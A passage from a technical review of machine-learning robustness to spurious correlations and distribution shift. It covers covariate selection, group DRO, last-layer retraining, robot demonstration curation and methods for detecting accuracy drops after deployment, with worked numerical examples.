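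They add a simulation in which the causal predictor predicts better once the effect of the other cues changes sign. This is weaker evidence for using only causal cues than it seems, because in their formula the supposedly non-causal cues help to generate the outcome. The result depends on which links are stable, whether or not the cues are called causal. The dispute over benchmarks applies here too, since these tasks may all lack a reversal like the one in colour's link to the outcome.

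### A proxy for a hidden cause

The least realistic premise is probably that the data include every cause. When a cause is missing, the other causes may no longer be an invariant set, as in the employment example where education was missing. A cue that does not affect the outcome can then serve as a proxy for the missing cause.

Zuo and Wang work through a case with two causes, C₁ and C₂, and a proxy, X:

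Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The causes and both noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody observes C₁. The best prediction from the observed cause alone is C₂, which leaves an error of C₁ plus the noise in Y. The average squared error is therefore 1 + 1 = 2.

Adding X helps because X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, which makes it a noisy measurement of the missing cause. The measurement is half signal and half noise, so the best estimate of C₁ is half of it:

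prediction = C₂ + ½(X + C₂) = 1.5 × C₂ + 0.5 × X

The error now consists of half of C₁, half of the noise in X, and all of the noise in Y, so its average square is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5. Keep both predictors as they are and change the environment:

| Change in the new environment | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of any size added to C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 2 added to X | 2 | 2 |
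| Noise of variance 8 added to X | 2 | 3.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

Neither including the proxy X nor using only the observed causes is best in every environment. Noise added to X raises the mean squared error by a quarter of the noise's variance, because X has a weight of one half. Including X is worse than leaving it out once that variance exceeds 2. If the hidden cause shifts instead, a predictor that uses only the observed causes misses the whole change, while one that includes X captures half of it.

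Searching for an invariant set doesn't help here. If the mean of C₁ differs between the training environments, the average outcome for any given values of C₂ and X also differs, so with enough data ICP would reject every subset. Predicting the overall average of Y instead gives a higher error in every one of these environments than using C₂ alone.

### Choosing cues separately for each environment

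Zuo and Wang propose to decide whether to use the proxy after seeing the new environment's cues, but before seeing any of its outcomes. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), has these steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate subset of cues on the pooled training data.
2. Measure every predictor's error in each training environment.
3. Summarize each environment by statistics of its cues alone, such as their variances and correlations.
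4. Train a selector that uses these statistics to choose the subset with the lowest expected error.
5. In a new environment, calculate the same statistics from a batch of unlabelled cases and use the subset that the selector chooses.

In the example, the variance of X normally exceeds that of C₂ by 2. Noise added to C₂ raises both variances equally, but noise added to X raises only the variance of X. With the weights above and no shift in the mean of C₁, the right rule is to drop X when the difference between the two variances exceeds 4.

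In simulated environments with varying amounts of all three changes, EACS had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping X and 3.38 for never using it. But EACS learned nothing useful when no training environment had disturbed the proxy. It also did worse than always keeping X, with an error of 2.80 compared with 2.49, when outcomes were very noisy and there were only five training environments for each kind of change.

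The method also has a limit that more training data cannot remove. Suppose noise of variance 8 affects C₁ instead of X. The observed cues then have the same distribution as when the noise affects X, and the variance of X is 11 in both cases. Using both cues gives an error of 3.5 either way. Using C₂ alone gives an error of 2 if the noise is in X and 10 if it is in C₁. No rule based only on the unlabelled cues can make the right choice in both cases. The two-cue example had the same problem, because counting how often the cues agreed could not show which one had changed.

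Zuo and Wang tested EACS on two real datasets. The first was 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and temperature, how warm it felt, humidity and wind speed as cues. The second was 1.66 million census records on income, with the states and Puerto Rico as environments and 590 columns as cues. The census data had too many cues for EACS to try every subset, so it learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each cue in each environment. Zuo and Wang compared EACS with fixed predictors and with a "contextual" predictor, which lets the weight on every cue vary with the environment's statistics.

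| Method | Error on rentals | Error on income |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Ordinary least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| ICP | 47.44 | Too many subsets to test |

EACS had 3.7% lower error than ordinary least squares for rentals and 0.4% lower error for income, but Zuo and Wang acknowledge that the income differences are small relative to the variation between test sets. Cross-validation on the rental data chose γ = 1 for anchor regression, which makes it the same as least squares, and ICP accepted no subset of predictors.

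The contextual predictor did better than EACS on both datasets, though only barely on income, so the case for restricting adaptation to the choice of cues rests mainly on simulations. In the simulations, EACS did better when the data included five or more irrelevant cues, or when shifts were much weaker in training than in the test. One result on income shows the danger of greater flexibility. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with simple averages and proportions, the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.18, most of it from Alaska, whose statistics were far outside the range of the training states. The predictor's error on Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares.

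### Hidden confounding as the explanation for ERM's results

Reddy and colleagues also attribute ERM's success to missing causes. They study a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both the cues and the outcome. When its distribution changes, the frequency of the cues, the frequency of the outcome and the link between them can all change at once, so methods that assume one of these stays fixed may fail. The conference version, *When Shift Happens* (2026), claims to prove that generalizing under such a shift requires learning relationships specific to each environment as well as the invariant ones.

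In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the cue within each environment, but environments with higher cue values have lower outcomes overall. A regression on the pooled data therefore predicts that the outcome falls as the cue rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox, and IRM gives a similarly wrong result. Adding statistics that describe each environment's cues recovers the right direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improves the predictions further.

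The general proof in the 2025 preprint is less convincing. When the cues cause the outcome, it assumes that knowing the outcome never reduces how much the cues reveal about the environment. But if a cue nearly always equals the outcome, someone who already knows the outcome can learn almost nothing more from the cue.

The preprint's measurements also have a problem. Reddy and colleagues measure concept shift as the information the environment adds about the outcome once the cues are known. This cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no outcome, yet their estimates are close to 2 for seven of the eight datasets.

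Hidden confounding alone also can't explain ERM's success, because ERM fails in the Simpson's paradox simulation when it has only the one cue. It does well if the additional cues carry information about the confounder and their link to the confounder stays stable. Reddy and colleagues prove that adding such cues increases the information available about the outcome within each environment, but this doesn't guarantee that a predictor fitted before the shift will use that information correctly afterwards, as the reversal of colour showed. In Zuo and Wang's example, X still carries some information about C₁ after X becomes noisy, but the old weight of one half is then too large.

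## Rebalancing the data and training for the worst case

A designer who suspects a particular cue can leave all the cues in place and change how much each training item counts. In the two-cue example, the designer divides the training items into four groups by outcome and colour. Colour indicates the right class in two groups, which together hold 85% of the items, and the wrong class in the other two. The designer then weights the items so that each group counts for a quarter of the total. An item with a misleading colour now counts 5.7 times as much as one whose colour is right, and colour matches the outcome in 50% of the weighted data. Colour's log-odds therefore fall from 1.73 to zero. Shape is right 75% of the time in every group, so its log-odds stay at 1.10 and the predictor follows shape alone.

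Following shape instead of colour costs ten points of accuracy in training and gains 65 after colour reverses.

Researchers usually judge such methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the predictor does worst. The ordinary predictor scores 0% on this measure because it misclassifies every item with a misleading colour. The rebalanced predictor scores 75%.

### Choosing what to protect against

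Equal weights amount to a guess about the mix of groups in deployment. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the guess with a set of possible distributions and looks for the predictor that does best on whichever of them is worst for it:

minimize over *f*: maximum over *Q* in the set: average loss of *f* on *Q*

The choice of set decides everything. Here are four sets for the two-cue example, with each predictor's lowest accuracy on any distribution in the set:

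| Set of distributions | Follows colour | Follows shape | DRO prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of the two training environments | 80% | 75% | Colour |
| Any mixture of the four outcome-and-colour groups | 0% | 75% | Shape |
| Any mixture of the four outcome-and-shape groups | 85% | 0% | Colour |
| Any half of the training cases | 70% | 50% | Colour |

Colour's validity is at least 80% in any mixture of the training environments, so protecting against such mixtures doesn't help when it drops to 10%. Grouping by shape protects against a change in shape, which doesn't occur. The last set needs no groups, but it fails too, because the worst half for a predictor is the half that contains all its mistakes, and following shape produces more mistakes in training than following colour. DRO doesn't discover which cue is spurious, so the designer has to supply that knowledge by choosing the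 set.

### Group DRO and Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used mixtures of groups, on the grounds that a much broader set can produce overly pessimistic models. The average loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group, so the maximum over all mixtures is just the loss on that group. Their algorithm, group DRO, starts with equal weights on the groups and repeats these steps:

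1. Pick a group at random, and a training case from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(step size × loss on that case), then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that case, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

With four groups and a step size of 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight from 25% to 28.9%. Groups on which the model keeps doing badly gradually gain influence. Every training case must have a group label, but the model doesn't need group labels after training.

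To test the method, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, which became a standard benchmark. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. That leaves 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The bird always determines the label, so in principle a network could ignore the background without losing accuracy.

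Group DRO gave disappointing results at first. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, including the worst, and leaves almost nothing for group DRO to reduce. The method worked well only with strong regularization, meaning restrictions that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50.

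| Settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3%, worst group 60.0% | 97.4%, worst group 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7%, worst group 21.3% | 96.6%, worst group 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8%, worst group 6.7% | 93.2%, worst group 86.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO with standard settings as no better than ordinary training, which matches the results on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious cue to blond hair, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO with standard settings scored 17 points higher than ordinary training.

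A regularized model has to make some errors on its training data. Under the strong penalty, the model from ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Overfitting was still worse on small groups. Accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 2, the value that did best on validation data, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by about three points.

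Giving the groups equal weight did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds, scoring 88.0% on the worst group against 91.4% for group DRO after a wider search over settings. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation words are a cue to contradiction, equal weighting scored 64.8% on the worst group, below ordinary training (66.4%) and well below group DRO (77.7%). Some groups are harder to learn than others, so equal weights don't necessarily produce equal losses.

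Group DRO can also help when the groups are only roughly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups using whether the person wore lipstick instead of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

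### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, but *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that this is often unnecessary. The earlier layers of an image classifier compute features, and the last layer uses a weighted sum of them to choose a class. If the features already describe the bird, only the last layer's weights need to change.

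Researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested the networks on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

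The last column barely changes. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background had learned features for recognizing birds, but it gave them too little weight because the background was an easy cue that was nearly always right.

The repair discards the last layer and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. In the two-cue example, refitting the two weights on balanced data leaves the weight on shape at 1.10 and moves the weight on colour to zero. On Waterbirds, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

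The result depends on the features containing the reliable cue. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, although Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar results with networks trained from scratch on artificial images. Each of these images had a handwritten digit on top as the spurious cue and a harder picture below. The new last layer could recover the harder cue in most versions, but not fully when the digit always matched the label and the picture below was a photograph of a car or truck. When ImageNet networks were tested on images whose shape and texture conflict, retraining the last layer raised the share of shape-based decisions only from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on images without their usual textures raised it to 81.4%.

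### Inferring the groups from a model's errors

Someone still has to record the background of each image in the balanced set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to do without group labels in training:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early, while it still relies on the easy cue.
2. Collect the training cases that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model with each of those cases repeated λ times.

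This works in the two-cue example. The first model follows colour, so its errors are exactly the items with a misleading colour, and a λ of 5.7 restores the balance. The predictor follows shape for any λ between about 1.9 and 17, still follows colour below that range, and predicts the opposite of what colour indicates above it.

The designer would usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data. This method selects the ordinarily trained model, with a λ of 1, over the repaired one, because the ordinary model scores higher on such data. To see that the repaired model is better, the designer has to know which held-out items have a misleading colour, and that requires group labels.

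Liu and colleagues measured this effect for their own method and two others. One is a form of DRO that protects every subset of the data above a certain size. The other, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, settings chosen by average accuracy | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average accuracy | CelebA, by worst group |
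|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| DRO over subsets | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

Without group labels for choosing the settings, none of the three is clearly better than ordinary training. A few labels can be enough. Just Train Twice scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of only 119 images, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. Knowing which cue to label is harder, and Liu and colleagues concede that this may be difficult in real applications.

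One way around the problem is to choose settings by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does this for comparisons without group labels. Choosing this way may help when the neglected group belongs mostly to a rare class. It wouldn't help in the two-cue example, because following colour gives 85% accuracy in both classes.

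The first model can also identify the wrong groups. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that it may overfit, and a model that fits every training case leaves no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the first model's errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds made up only 19% of the errors. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a group is missing from the training data. Reweighting cannot increase that group's influence because there are no cases to weight.

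Kirichenko and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from all this. Virtually every method uses group labels to choose its settings, so anyone who has such labels should also train on them. Their comparison on Waterbirds supports the advice:

| Method | Use of group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
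| Equal-sized groups, other images discarded | All training and validation images | 89.1% | Not reported |
| Group DRO | All training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, for training and choosing settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The third row is remarkable because making the groups equal on Waterbirds leaves only 56 images in each, or 224 of the original 4,795. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because reported worst-group accuracy varies between papers even for ordinary training. In their comparisons of methods, Sagawa and colleagues report 63.7%, Liu and colleagues 72.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%.

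### Benchmarks that disagree

The best method on Waterbirds may not be a good choice elsewhere. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group results and found that last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. Across methods, results on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

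Part of the explanation is that the benchmarks don't measure the same thing. Bell and colleagues estimate how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious cue:

*K* = log of (likelihood of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model / their likelihood under an ordinary model)

*K* is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made predictions for the worst group worse, so something other than a spurious cue must make NICO++ hard. The benchmark ImageNetBG failed more basic checks, because ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups and the 22 methods evaluated all scored about the same.

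They recommend calculating *K* for one's own data and using the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. On five of eight test datasets, this did at least as well as choosing a method by its average over benchmarks, but it was never better by much more than a point. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, it picked a method that did 7.7 points worse than resampling the groups to equal size. Across the eight datasets, the recommended methods averaged 71.8% on the worst group, while resampling every time averaged 72.3%. Plain resampling was also among the most consistent methods across benchmarks, so their evidence supports it better than it supports choosing a method by *K*.

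Newer comparisons haven't settled the matter. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy for its own method on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Its main comparison covers only methods that use group labels throughout, and it repeats the objection that every method ultimately relies on such labels to select the final model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also sorts rival methods by the labels they need, and lists Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining among those that need them for validation.

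*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests group DRO and last-layer retraining with both true and inferred group labels. The test with inferred labels is closer to what a designer without labels would face. The study ranks methods mainly by accuracy averaged over the groups, not by worst-group accuracy. In the two-cue example, the average is 50% for following colour and 75% for following shape, so it favours the same predictor as worst-group accuracy does, but an average can hide one poor group among several good ones. The 2026 work on latent groups still uses ResNet-50 for Waterbirds, a design about ten years old, so its results are weak evidence of how much today's largest models would gain.

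### Removing misleading demonstrations

Rebalancing can also help a system that acts, such as a robot. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pull a book from a shelf by imitating demonstrations. The arm was supposed to pull vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations included equal numbers of both moves, but the horizontal pulls more often had a white background. In the tests, where the background was always white, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded in only 44% of 25 trials.

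Instead of labelling the backgrounds, Agia and colleagues worked backwards from the results. They counted a successful trial as +1 and a failed one as −1, and estimated for each demonstration

influence = average over trials of (result × how much the demonstration encouraged the robot's actions in that trial)

The estimate comes from the gradients of the trained model, so there was no need to retrain the robot without each demonstration in turn. A demonstration with a strongly negative influence encouraged actions that led to failure. The method singled out horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Once retrained without the harmful demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11.

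Another method, Demo-SCORE, trained a classifier to tell scenes in successful trials from scenes in failed ones. Failures tended to involve a stacked book, so the classifier appeared to predict failure from the book and not the background. Methods that favoured smooth, consistent demonstrations kept the horizontal pulls and improved results very little.

The robot's developers used the results of 25 trials in front of the white background, but nobody had to name the spurious cue. Those results served the same purpose as group labels in Just Train Twice. The developers also had to decide how many demonstrations to remove, and estimating the demonstrations' influence took about as much computation as training the robot.

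In another task, the robot had learned to move a recycling bin mostly by sliding it, and a hidden change in the bin's weight distribution made every trial fail. Demo-SCORE needs some successes to compare with the failures, so it couldn't run. CUPID could still trace the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and retraining on the curated data raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. The same curated data also improved π0, a robot model with broad pretraining, when it was fine-tuned on the task. Pretraining alone had not taught π0 to ignore the unreliable demonstrations.

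## Detecting that a link has changed

The robot's developers knew it was failing because they saw books fall. The operator of a deployed predictor may see only cues and predictions, while the outcomes arrive later or never. An operator who has the outcomes can detect a broken link by noticing that errors have become more common. Otherwise, the operator has to infer the change from the cues, which is sometimes impossible even with unlimited data.

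### Counting errors as outcomes arrive

The classic detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running total of the evidence that the error rate has risen from an old value, p₀, to a new one, p₁:

after an error, add ln(p₁ / p₀)

after a correct prediction, add ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)), which is negative

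if the total falls below zero, reset it to zero

if the total reaches the threshold, raise an alarm

Without the reset, a long good period would build up credit that could hide a later failure.

In the two-cue example, a predictor that follows colour is wrong on 15% of cases in training and 90% after colour reverses. If the operator tunes CUSUM to that change, each error adds 1.79 to the running total and each correct prediction subtracts 2.14. After the reversal, the total grows by an average of 0.9 × 1.79 − 0.1 × 2.14 = 1.40 per case. Dividing the threshold by this gain gives a rough detection delay. The table shows the same calculation for smaller changes, with the detector tuned to each.

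| Error rate after the change | Average gain per case | Delay, threshold 6.9 | Delay, threshold 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.40 | 5 cases | 7 cases |
| 30% | 0.072 | 96 cases | 128 cases |
| 20% | 0.0090 | 760 cases | 1,020 cases |

The thresholds are the logarithms of 1,000 and 10,000. While the error rate is still 15%, CUSUM will run for an average of at least 1,000 cases with the lower threshold, or 10,000 with the higher one, before it raises a false alarm. Using the higher threshold lengthens the detection delay by only a third. The size of the change affects the delay far more, since a five-point rise in the error rate takes about 150 times as many labelled cases to detect as a complete reversal.

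The operator must choose p₁, the error rate the detector is tuned to, in advance. A detector tuned to 20% takes about 27 cases to detect a jump to 90%, because each error adds little to its total. If the detector is tuned to 90% and the rate rises to only 20%, the total tends to fall, so only a chance run of errors can trigger an alarm.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, doesn't need either error rate in advance. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at different points. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

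√(½ × (1/n_old + 1/n_new) × ln(4n / δ))

it drops the older part and reports a change. Here n_old and n_new are the sizes of the parts, n is their sum, and a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. The window grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change, so it also gives the operator an up-to-date estimate of the error rate.

Suppose the window holds 10,000 cases with an error rate of 15%, and δ is 0.002. By this formula, ADWIN needs about 15 new cases to detect a jump to 90% and about 5,300 to detect a rise to 20%. The comparison with CUSUM is rough because the two detectors' false-alarm settings aren't equivalent, but not knowing what change to expect clearly delays detection. A tighter formula that uses the variance of the results shortens the delay.

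### Alarms only for harmful changes

An operator may not want an alarm for every small rise in errors. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that raises an alarm only when the average loss has clearly risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it remains valid when the operator checks it after every case. In the paper's simulation, a standard confidence bound set to a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when checked once, but quickly exceeded it when checked repeatedly as data arrived.

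A test built as a series of bets can avoid this. Suppose the predictor made errors on 15% of 1,000 labelled cases before deployment. The operator allows 2.5 percentage points for sampling error, roughly the margin in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, and 5 points of tolerance, and so wants an alarm only if the error rate is above 22.5%. The operator starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 2.55 after each error and by 0.55 after each correct prediction. At an error rate of exactly 22.5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. At lower error rates, the capital shrinks on average. In either case, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the monitoring lasts.

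Four errors in a row bring the capital to 42, so the test detects the reversal of colour almost as fast as CUSUM. If the error rate rises only to 20%, the average multiplier is 0.95 and the test does not respond to the change, as intended. Podkopaev and Ramdas use more refined bets to calculate a lower bound on the current error rate that holds at all times. They raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the old error rate plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

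That guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, but it can make a late failure slower to detect. After 100 cases at the old error rate, the capital in the example would be so small that the test would need about 52 cases to detect the reversal instead of 5. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ cases, where δ is each test's chance of ever raising a false alarm. With δ at 0.001, that is at least 1,000 cases, the same guarantee that CUSUM gives with a threshold of 6.9. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) studies a related scheme, whose expected delay is shorter when the average loss rises more.

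Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a small network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Shifting the digits consistently triggered an alarm, but blurring them or drawing a zigzag over them did not, even though a person would arguably find shifting the mildest of the three changes. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. The visible difference in the inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model has lost.

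### What the cues alone can't reveal

Without outcomes, the operator of the two-cue predictor can still count how often the cues agree. Here are three ways in which the environment might change:

| | Training | Colour fails | Shape fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour is right | 85% | 10% | 85% | 15% |
| Shape is right | 75% | 75% | 21.4% | 25% |
| Cues agree | 67.5% | 30% | 30% | 67.5% |
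| Accuracy when following colour | 85% | 10% | 85% | 15% |

If colour fails, CUSUM applied to the disagreements, with a threshold of 6.9, would raise an alarm after about 24 unlabelled cases. But it would raise the same alarm just as quickly if shape failed, which does not harm a predictor that follows colour. Each combination of shape and colour has the same frequency whichever of the two cues fails, so the operator could not determine from any amount of unlabelled data whether the predictor is right 10% or 85% of the time. If both cues fail as in the last column, the inputs look exactly as they did in training, so nothing computed from them could reveal the 70-point fall in accuracy.

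Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general limit on estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new environment without labels from it. Labelled data from the old environment, unlabelled data from the new one and any assumptions about the shift determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if they also determine P(Y | X) in the new environment. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor for that environment.

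Either of two common assumptions lets the operator reuse the old labelled cases by reweighting them. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) stays the same, so the operator can reweight the old cases to match the new mix of cues, provided that they include every kind of input found in the new cases. Under label shift, P(X | Y) stays the same, so the operator can work out the new frequency of each outcome from the new cues, then reweight the old cases to match.

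The same data may fit both label shift and covariate shift but imply a different accuracy under each. Suppose half of a population has a condition, and a test is positive for 90% of the people who have it and 20% of those who don't. The test is right 85% of the time, and 55% of people test positive. In a new population, only 27% test positive. Under label shift, the 90% and 20% rates stay the same, so 10% of people must have the condition and the test's accuracy is 81%. Under covariate shift, positive and negative results are each right as often as before, so the accuracy is 87%. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can be correct for both kinds of shift, even if the operator knows that one of them has occurred.

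In the two-cue example, the operator could rule out label shift, because the cues agree on 67.5% of cases in both classes and no mix of classes would lower that to 30%. The covariate shift assumption fits the unlabelled data perfectly, but it gives an estimated accuracy of 74%, which is wrong whether colour or shape has failed.

### Tests on the inputs

Many monitoring systems compare new inputs with old ones using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. These tests judge a whole batch of inputs; flagging a single unusual input is a separate problem. The simplest approach, testing one cue at a time, would miss the reversal of colour because only the agreement between the cues changes.

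In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) show that testing cues separately can miss a change in the correlation between them. Their two cues were uncorrelated in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. With 50,000 cases from each dataset, testing each cue separately detected no difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). They also trained a model to predict the product of the cues and used Shapley values to calculate how much each cue contributed to each prediction. The same test on those contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

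Tests on the raw inputs can also raise an alarm about a cue that doesn't contribute to the model's predictions. Mougan and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones by the cues' contributions, and report a shift if it does better than guessing. The classifier is always linear, which limits the shifts it can detect. For a model that adds up independent cues, they give each cue's contribution as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. By that formula, the contributions of shape and colour would each have the same distribution before and after the reversal, so a linear classifier would miss the change in their agreement. The method offers hints about where to look, but Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't overcome the impossibility result.

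### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's confidence is another source of evidence that needs no outcomes. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new cases, which is correct only if the model's confidence is still accurate there. Garg and colleagues propose a different estimate, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. On labelled cases from the old environment, find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate.
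2. In the new environment, use the share of cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

If a model is wrong on 15% of old cases and its confidence is below 0.7 on 15% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If 28% of new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 72%. Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which two copies of a model disagree. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, for models calibrated on old data. The ATC figures are for a version that measures confidence by entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

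| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creation of CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Natural shifts of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 13 broad ImageNet classes, familiar subtypes | 10.9 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| The same 13 classes, new subtypes | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| 26 classes of non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

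ATC was the most accurate in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for an operator who wants to know whether accuracy has fallen by 5 points. The results also date from 2022 and come from older networks. *ODP Bench*, a later comparison, found that most such methods generally fail on natural shifts.

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simple task with a spurious cue. Suppose shape always points to the right class, with a strength spread evenly between 0.2 and 2, while colour has a strength of 1 and sometimes points to the wrong class. When colour is wrong, the model makes an error if shape is weaker than 1, which happens 44% of the time. Its total score is between −0.4 and 0.4 if shape is between 0.6 and 1.4, which also happens 44% of the time. When colour is right, the model is correct and its score is always at least 1.2. The share of scores between −0.4 and 0.4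 therefore equals the error rate, however often colour is wrong.

The proof depends on the distribution of shape staying the same. If the greatest strength of shape fell from 2 to 1.2, the model would be wrong on 80% of the items with a misleading colour, but only 60% of those items would have scores below the threshold. ATC would then overestimate accuracy.

ATC also fails in the original two-cue example, where shape is wrong a quarter of the time. Confidence there is 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they don't. To match the training error of 15%, ATC has to count 46% of the less confident cases as errors. If the cues agree on 30% of cases, ATC therefore estimates an accuracy of 68%, whichever cue has failed, and average confidence gives 74%. The true accuracy is 10% if colour has failed and 85% if shape has, and neither estimate is close to either figure.

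### Agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that when networks' accuracies before and after a shift fall on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree before and after it fall on a line with the same slope and offset. An operator can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before.

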